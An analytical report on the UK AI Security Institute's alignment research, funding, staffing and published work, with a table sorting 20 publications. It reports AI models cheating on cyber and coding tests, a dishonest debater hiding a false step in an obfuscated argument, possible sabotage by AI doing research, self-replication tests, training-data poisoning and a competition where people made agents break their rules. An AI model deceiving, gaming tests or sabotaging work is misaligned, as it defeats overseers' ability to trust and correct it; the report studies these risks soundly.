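Debate is one way to train models to be honest. Two models point out each other's mistakes, and training rewards the winner. People can't reliably judge a long technical answer from a system that knows more than they do, but they may be able to judge a dispute about one small step of it. Researchers hope this makes telling the truth the best way to win.

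The *obfuscated arguments problem* threatens this hope. Suppose a dishonest model supports its answer with two claims, supports each of those with two more, and continues for 20 levels. The argument rests on 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, small claims. If one of them is false, the answer may be wrong, but an honest opponent that doesn't know which one would have to search through them all. The dishonest model can produce this argument quickly, but the time needed to refute it grows exponentially with the number of levels. The team hoped to show that honest models can still win if the arguments meet certain conditions, and then to relax those conditions.

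The team also works on *asymptotic guarantees*, which are proofs that a model will have some property, such as honesty, if its training has converged (settled on a final strategy). These proofs don't establish that training will converge. For example, a model might never try the honest strategy, and so never learn that honesty is rewarded. The team therefore needs other theory and experiments to show that real training gets close enough to convergence. Even then, a method that makes a model honest on average could allow a single disastrous lie.

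A product team would understandably leave this work alone, because it concerns systems that nobody has built, its proofs rely on assumptions that real models don't meet, and it wouldn't improve a chatbot due out in a few months. But theorists need little equipment, so a large AI company or a university could easily afford to employ ten of them.

### The Alignment Project

The institute also funds outside alignment research through the Alignment Project, a grant fund it launched in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. That was more than the roughly $12 million Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had spent on technical alignment and oversight the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI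 and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose the projects. Researchers at 466 institutions sent more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 after considering how relevant, feasible, original and usable each project was, and whether the team could carry it out. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and about one in 13 of the original applicants received a grant.

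The fund's choices were adventurous. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, including by controlling what the systems remember. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. The non-profit LawZero is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the fund's advisory board, a potential conflict of interest that the institute should explain.

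Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. The average is about £450,000, which would pay three researchers for 18 months if each cost £100,000 a year. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects will get up to $165,000 a year each. If they all received the maximum, CIFAR's $1 million would also last about 18 months. The fund made its first awards only in February 2026, so it is too soon to judge it by its results.

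The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business among the fund's backers, alongside charities, investors, and British, Canadian and Australian public bodies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The fund also offers venture capital from private investors to projects that could become businesses.

Company money could help pay for research that no single company would fund alone. But it weakens the claim that the fund is free of commercial pressure, because a researcher who wants a second grant may hesitate to publish a paper showing that OpenAI's main safety method doesn't work. The risk is small if the companies have no say in who gets the money. The institute could show whether they do by publishing the terms of each company's contribution.

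The fund's future is a bigger worry. In February the government said that a second round of grants would open that summer. In March the AI Security Institute still expected this in *Our priority research areas*. By August the institute said on the project's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. After that change, a mathematician who had spent the spring preparing an application would have little reason to rely on the institute's timetable.

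The institute's smaller Challenge Fund suits slow research even less. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, it gives up to £200,000, normally pays monthly in arrears once researchers have reported on their milestones, and asks applicants for "clear pathways to impact". These conditions are sensible for building software but would be awkward for someone trying to prove a theorem, who may have nothing to report for a year.

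### Pressure from ministers and the job market

Money hasn't been the main problem so far. The institute already had a generous settlement of £240 million over four years, and in October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the Budget's wider £500 million package as money for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Ministers want results from all of these soon.

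Ministers also give the institute urgent jobs. On 30 November 2026, Burnham announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. He also offered its expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. No minister could ignore such an increase, and the same experts may be needed to work on the attacks, the standards and the long-term research.

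Yet the institute's advice to Burnham made a good case for long-term research. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote in their letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The alignment team's job was to find such proof.

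By then the team had lost some of its leading researchers. In June 2026 Irving and two colleagues, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, announced that they were starting a non-profit, now called Resolution, with researchers from Timaeus, another alignment group. More of the institute's alignment researchers were to join them. They hope to raise $100–150 million initially and have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

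The government is not to blame for all of this. Irving was moving back to California for family reasons, stayed on as an adviser, and writes that the institute gained more freedom within government as it produced results. Still, a team that depends on a few people is fragile, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute pays less than private firms. Fixed-term contracts would make this worse, because someone hired for two years has little reason to begin a project that may take five. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* listed one job under alignment, leading work on the risks of AI agents and ways to reduce them. That is a more immediate subject than honesty in superintelligent systems, though one advertisement doesn't prove that the institute has changed direction.

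### Two institutes renamed

Ministers renamed the British institute on 14 February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". They said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Long-term research continued. The research agenda that followed still included honesty in superintelligent systems, and the Alignment Project began five months after the renaming. The new name may even have helped this research, if it made the institute easier to defend to people who associated "safety" with censorship.

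The American institute had a harder time. On the first day of Donald Trump's second term, a White House personnel office memo suggested that agencies consider dismissing staff on probation, who are easier to dismiss than other civil servants. The institute was so new that almost all its staff were on probation. Hyperdimensional calls the memo a potential "existential threat" to the institute, though the dismissals didn't happen and the administration later clarified that it wasn't ordering any. The essay points out that the institute had published nothing on the social issues that made "AI safety" unpopular with Republicans, but its name and its origins under Joe Biden were enough to put it in danger.

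In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mission was to be industry's main contact in government, develop voluntary standards, and test AI systems for national security risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies. Testing remained because both parties could support it. Research into the safety of future systems no longer clearly fit the mission, and a scientist several years into such a project would have had to justify it on other grounds.

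### How far ahead each can plan

| | Formal commitment | What has happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | A four-year budget from 2026–27 | Its chief scientist stayed about two years, and its alignment fund has made one round of grants |
| University grant | About 18 months for the Canadian projects at the full rate; large research grants often last three to five years | The alignment grants are too recent to judge |
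| Company team | None | Human feedback took five years to go from an early paper (2017) to wide use in chatbots (2022) |

A company can support a safety method for five years if the method eventually improves its product. A state institute's four-year budget doesn't commit it to a particular line of research, so the budget is less dependable than it looks. The AI Security Institute, for example, says it has adjusted its programme in response to "government and international priorities" as well as changes in AI. University grants can also be short, but a tenured professor can keep working on the same question between grants and after they end.

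Research on debate has lasted longer than any of these arrangements. Irving proposed debate eight years ago, has worked on it at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the institute, and now plans to continue at Resolution. A government that wanted long-term research could therefore fund good researchers for five or more years and let them take the money wherever they go. This would protect the work from a change of minister better than hiring them as civil servants would.

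Irving distinguishes between institute work that is good because it takes place inside government and work that is good because the institute is "an independent research org full of talented people". Alignment theory seems to belong to the second group. It needs no secret intelligence or official standing, and researchers who did it at the institute now expect to do it at a non-profit. They chose not to join an AI company because most company safety research, in their view, has "collapsed into too few total bets". If they are right, the public needs someone outside the companies to do this work, but it doesn't have to be the government.

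### When AI does the research

Slow research may be a poor investment if superhuman AI arrives before it is finished, which Resolution's founders think could happen within a few years. A ten-year programme begun in 2026 might then produce its best results too late to matter. AI may also soon do the research itself, in which case a government could get more for its money by spending it later on computing power. In June 2026 the founders pointed to an AI system's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI has since solved much harder problems.

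The opposite view is that fast progress makes theory more urgent. Companies can test a method on today's models and fix what goes wrong, but they may not get the chance to fix a failure in a system more capable than they are. AI systems that can do mathematics should also speed up theoretical work more than work that has to wait for human volunteers or laboratory results. Someone still has to judge whether the AI's research is good. Resolution's founders argue that choosing the right definitions and theorems takes judgement that models lacked in mid-2026, and that theory helps to filter out false progress. The institute was concerned that an AI doing the research might sabotage it or be "honest but wrong". Both risks are reasons to study honesty before handing the rest of the research over to AI.

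Whether long-term alignment research finishes before superhuman AI arrives depends partly on what else AI speeds up. Suppose a line of research needs five years at today's pace and superhuman AI is three years away. If AI doubles the speed of the research after the first year, the remaining four years of work take two, and the research finishes just in time. But if AI also doubles the speed at which companies build better models, superhuman AI arrives after two years and the research is a year late.

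This weakens the case for programmes that are useful only once complete, but does much less damage to the case for research that produces useful results along the way, including bad news. If theorists showed next year that debate can't keep advanced models honest, companies could stop relying on it and ministers would have a strong reason to ask them to slow down. Resolution's founders want to stay outside the AI companies partly because they "might need to yell" if they find only obstacles. A civil servant can't easily do that, but de Zoete and Burnikell's letter reached the prime minister in a day, and he read parts of it aloud to Parliament.

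## What the UK institute has published

The four claims for a state research programme are about what a government institute could do better than anyone else. The AI Security Institute's publications show how often its research has needed those advantages, though they don't cover the work it keeps secret.

### How the sorting works

The sorting here is this report's own. It asks five questions about each paper:

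- Did it need a large trial with human participants?
- Did it need secret material or staff with security clearances?
- Did it need access that the public can't get to models from more than one company?
- Did it need a long research programme with no product in view?
- Did a company, university or other outside group publish comparable work at about the same time?

The first four questions match the four claims. The fifth checks whether outsiders were already doing the work, because if they were, it probably didn't depend on being in government. Such a paper isn't necessarily redundant, since one group can find something that another studying the same question missed.

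Half the sample is the ten papers in the AI Security Institute's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025). NeurIPS is one of the largest machine learning conferences. The other half is the ten most recent posts on the institute's blog, as of the end of October 2026, that reported results about AI models or their safeguards. The oldest is from 8 June. This excludes partnerships, policy statements, new software and work on the institute's own computer systems.

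The sorting also leaves out publications mainly about control protocols or ways to get around oversight. This removed one blog post and none of the NeurIPS papers. The post drew on tests of several AI companies' internal monitoring systems, so it would probably have counted as needing special access.

The answers are based mainly on the institute's short public summaries. "Possibly" means the summaries are unclear, and "no" in the last column of answers means only that there is no obvious match.

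**Papers presented at NeurIPS 2025**

| Paper | Human trial | Secrets | Special access | Long programme | Similar work elsewhere | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences against harmful fine-tuning | No | No | No | No | Yes | The services attacked are open to customers, and university researchers had attacked them before |
| Filtering training data | No | No | No | No | Yes | The institute worked with EleutherAI, a non-profit, and Anthropic published filtering experiments in 2025 |
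| Review of 445 benchmarks | No | No | No | No | Yes | The benchmarks were public, and Stanford researchers had assessed others in 2024 |
| Checklist for tests of AI agents | No | No | No | No | Yes | The institute contributed to a joint project, and Princeton researchers had criticised such tests in 2024 |
| SeCodePLT, a test of secure coding | No | No | No | No | Yes | The institute again contributed to a joint project, and Meta had published similar tests |
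| Competition to attack AI agents | Possibly | No | Possibly | No | Yes | About 2,000 people took part, and academics had run a similar contest in 2023 |
| RepliBench, on self-replication | No | No | No | No | Yes | The tasks need no secrets, and Fudan University researchers tested self-replication in 2024 |
| Social deception game | No | No | No | No | Yes | Academics had already set language models to play games with hidden roles |
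| Feature absorption | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | This is basic research on models' inner workings, which AI companies also study |
| Philosophy of interpretability | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | This is theory far from any product, and university philosophers were writing on the subject |

**Blog posts, June to October 2026**

| Publication | Human trial | Secrets | Special access | Long programme | Similar work elsewhere | Reason |
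|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering data for protein models | No | No | No | No | Yes | Anyone can download such models, and the makers of Evo 2, a biological model, had filtered out some viruses |
| Rebuilding biological AI tools | No | Possibly | No | No | Possibly | Choosing which tools matter may take secret advice, and OpenAI had tested agents on rebuilding AI research |
| Why Mythos 5 attacked | No | No | Possibly | No | Yes | The study compared rivals' models, and Anthropic published its own investigation the same day |
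| GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks | No | No | No | No | No | The study compared only OpenAI's models, in a new simulation |
| Incident report | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Rivals' models ran with safety filters off, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents too |
| Kimi K3's cyber skills | No | No | Possibly | No | Yes | The American models may not have been the public versions, and others compare Chinese and American models |
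| Cheating in cyber tests | No | No | Possibly | No | Yes | The tests may have included unreleased models, and OpenAI had reported cheating on coding tasks |
| Gap between open and closed models | No | No | No | No | Yes | Most of the models were on sale or free, and another study found a similar gap |
| Computing power and test scores | No | No | No | No | Yes | Released models should show the same effect, and Stanford researchers had studied repeated attempts |
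| RealityTest, on whether AI admits to being AI | No | No | No | No | Possibly | Anyone can put the question to a chatbot, and academics had collected such questions in 2021 |

**Totals for the 20 publications**

| Question | Yes | Possibly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large human trial | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Secrets or clearances | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Special access to several companies' models | 1 | 4 | 15 |
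| Long programme with no product in view | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Similar work elsewhere | 17 | 2 | 1 |

Three of the 20 publications clearly needed at least one of the four advantages, five more may have, and the other 12 needed none. Two of the three clear cases qualified because they were basic research, which universities also do, so only the incident report clearly needed something a university would struggle to get.

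These totals describe what the institute publishes, which may differ a good deal from how its staff spend their time. The secrets column was almost bound to come out as it did, because the institute doesn't publish its secret work. The column for human trials leaves out the persuasion study, which appeared in *Science* and falls outside both halves of the sample. Conference reviewers also tend to favour general methods, which universities are good at. Three of the ten blog posts came out of the accident in July 2026. A sample from earlier in the year would have included the evaluation of Mythos and a pilot study of how much AI helps people at work.

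### Three hard cases

The institute's competition to attack AI agents, run with Gray Swan AI, came closest to a large human trial. About 2,000 people tried to make agents break their rules in more than 40 realistic scenarios, and they succeeded over 60,000 times. But the competition was a search for weaknesses and lacked the comparison a trial needs, such as between people with an AI model and people without one. Beaumont described the successes as 62,000 "vulnerabilities", which overstates the number of distinct flaws, because there were about 1,500 successes per scenario and many must have exploited the same few flaws. The institute's backing may have helped to attract companies and contestants, but a security firm could run a contest like this without a government.

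The answer to every question was no for the study of GPT-6 Astra, yet it is among the hardest of the 20 to imagine coming from a university. A university could have run the simulation of July's attacks once the institute had built it, but university researchers would have had no transcripts of the original attacks to copy. The sorting also counts special access only when a paper covers several companies' models, which is harsh on this study. More of the institute's testing would pass if early access to a single company's model counted.

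The public benefited from the institute's research on filtering, but a grant to its collaborator, EleutherAI, might have funded the same work. At NeurIPS the two reported that removing harmful material from a model's training data can make the model ten times more resistant to hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do it. A company that sells access to a closed model can put filters around the model instead, so it has less to gain from a safeguard built in during training. Arrow's argument about shared knowledge therefore applies well here, even though Anthropic did some similar work. The institute's later result on protein models was more disappointing, because fine-tuning could undo the filtering, but it was also useful to the public.

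None of the five questions covers cost, which matters for some of the cyber tests. In its July briefing on computing power, the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A university could show on a small scale that extra computing power raises a model's score, but it would find it much harder to afford to repeat the exercise on every new frontier model. The government could also solve that by giving universities more computing time.

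### What a count of papers misses

Some of the institute's most useful products are software. Besides Inspect, Beaumont lists tools for running AI agents in sealed environments and for building cyber tests. He writes that governments, companies and academics around the world use them. The sorting rule also left out two tools from 2026, one for following what an agent did during a long test and another for deciding when a test has run long enough. Academics rarely get much credit for maintaining software, so a state institute may have a bigger advantage in this work than in writing papers.

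The institute's reports to companies are mostly private. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March, Narayan (2026) said that the institute's testing had found "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities". This work depends on access that companies don't give to everyone, and it isn't counted in the sorting.

In 2025 the institute also ran exercises and briefings with national security agencies and other parts of government, to help them plan for new AI capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. Beaumont gives no details. The institute may also do a good deal of secret research, which outsiders can't count. The 12 papers that needed no special advantage would look like a small part of its research if half its research time went on classified work, but more like the main part if only a tenth did.

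### The letter to the prime minister

The institute's advice to ministers is usually private too, but Burnham asked it to publish the four-page letter de Zoete and Burnikell sent him on 29 November 2026. In the passages Burnham read to MPs, which Byrne transcribed, the two directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build better AI without human involvement. They warned, with the same uncertainty, that AI could outrun human control, but they stated their doubts about current safety methods more firmly.

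A Reuters story in The Straits Times attributes to the letter the claim that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those words come after the quotation ends and appear to be Burnham's own. The difference matters because the directors' sentence was about uncertainty, not how close the danger is.

Burnham then set out four principles for an international agreement. Under these principles, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The Prime Minister's Office also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham.

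The letter was only one cause of Burnham's intervention. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. He told MPs that his intervention had come from those conversations as well as from the institute. Even so, he quoted the institute's Sunday letter in Parliament on the Monday, and few academics could get that response from a prime minister.

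The letter is the strongest public example of what the institute calls state awareness. It is weaker evidence for the institute's own research programme, because METR and the companies had also published evidence on AI speeding up AI research. Ministers need advisers who can tell whether such evidence is good. People who do research themselves are plausibly better at this, but the letter alone can't show how much research they need to do.

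### Signs that anyone uses the research

The best evidence of influence would be a change that a company made to a model because of the institute's findings. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says that the institute is "already helping companies identify and fix vulnerabilities" before wide use. The government is praising its own institute, but Anthropic had the institute attack early versions of its classifiers, which suggests that the companies find the testing useful. The institute could publish the number of flaws it reported each year and the number that companies fixed within, say, three months, without describing any of them.

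There is clearer evidence that other governments use the institute's work. The American government's AI testing centre assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with the institute, and both found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber skills. In May 2026 The Star reported that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models, and that these rules had some similarities to the British approach. British ministers also use the institute's work. Narayan, for example, quoted its estimate of how fast cyber skills were growing.

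Companies sometimes publish with the institute, which suggests that they value it. Its study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that attackers may be able to corrupt a model's training data more easily than researchers had thought, by making only tiny changes. Beaumont calls it the largest study of its kind.

None of these examples comes from the ten NeurIPS papers. Conference papers usually influence other researchers first, and citations would measure that influence better than any improvement in model safety. The review of 445 benchmarks, for instance, found that popular tests often fail to measure what their designers intend, and made eight recommendations. Its success depends on whether benchmark developers follow those recommendations, which could take years to find out.

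### A waste of privileged staff, or the way to get them

The results look bad for the institute if its staff could otherwise have done work that only they can do. A researcher who spends six months on the philosophy of interpretability isn't using their security clearance or early access to unreleased models. On this reading, the institute should leave such papers to universities, whose researchers want to write them anyway.

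The other reading is that the papers help attract the researchers and make them good at the secret work. Suppose the institute has 100 researchers who spend 20% of their time on open research that others could do. That leaves the equivalent of 80 people for work that needs the institute's advantages. With the open research banned, the institute would do more of this work if fewer than 20 people left, but less if more than 20 left or if the best ones did. This calculation gives no value to the open papers themselves, so it undervalues research like the work on filtering.

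The 20% figure is invented, and the true one may well be lower. The institute says it contributed to two of the ten NeurIPS papers and collaborated on a third, so outsiders may have done most of the work on those three.

The institute finds it difficult to recruit, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) from the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. The people the institute wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. Civil service jobs normally require an open competition, so the institute asked for exceptions, which the law allows when the service needs them. The Commission let it hire a small number of people under a single approval, with limits on the kind of role and a requirement for technical and behavioural interviews. The scheme worked well enough for the Commission to expand it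 and offer it to other organisations.

Jade Leung credited this process with letting the institute compete for specialists, and neither Leung nor the Commission mentioned publishing. Faster hiring may therefore have helped recruitment more than publishing conference papers did. The institute's 2026 advertisement for a research leader also offers "direct access to advanced AI models and the authority of the British state". TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) points to another attraction, studying AI's dangers without the conflicts of interest that researchers face inside AI companies.

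But the same advertisement, Civil Service's *Chief Research Officer*, lists "a significant body of research work in frontier AI", with a record of original contributions, among the essential criteria. The institute also wants someone who can attract world-class researchers. If it hires its leaders for their published work, it should expect junior staff to care about publishing too. The institute had a booth at NeurIPS with set hours for meeting its staff, which is an easy way to find recruits among people who have just read its papers. Aghion and colleagues cite research showing that biologists accepted lower salaries in return for scientific freedom. This also suggests that letting staff publish helps the institute recruit, since it pays less than private firms.

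Short contracts strengthen the case for open research, because people who expect to look for another job in two years have good reason to want papers their next employer can read. DSIT's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024* explains that many of the department's recent exceptions were technical staff for the institute, some on short-term appointments because the civil service lacked their skills. The head of testing received a 24-month temporary appointment in April 2025, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025).

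However, other organisations get much of the benefit of the training. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at the institute, now mentors safety researchers at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Several of the alignment researchers have left for Resolution. Their work there may still benefit the public, but the institute has to replace them. The alignment team had plenty of freedom to publish, so these departures also show that such freedom isn't enough to keep people.

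The argument that open research trains staff has better support in red-teaming. The institute's red team attacks companies' safeguards and helps to improve them, and the NeurIPS paper on harmful fine-tuning is in the same field. Someone who has learned to defeat the defences of a public service can use the same skills on an unreleased model. The philosophy paper seems much less likely to help with a test due in three weeks.

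The recruitment argument is a plausible reason to let researchers spend some time on open work, but it doesn't justify every paper. The institute could test it by checking whether teams that publish a lot have higher job acceptance rates and keep staff longer than teams that publish little. Even its researchers on chemical and biological risks, whose work the public agenda leaves out, published two studies on the same day in October 2026.
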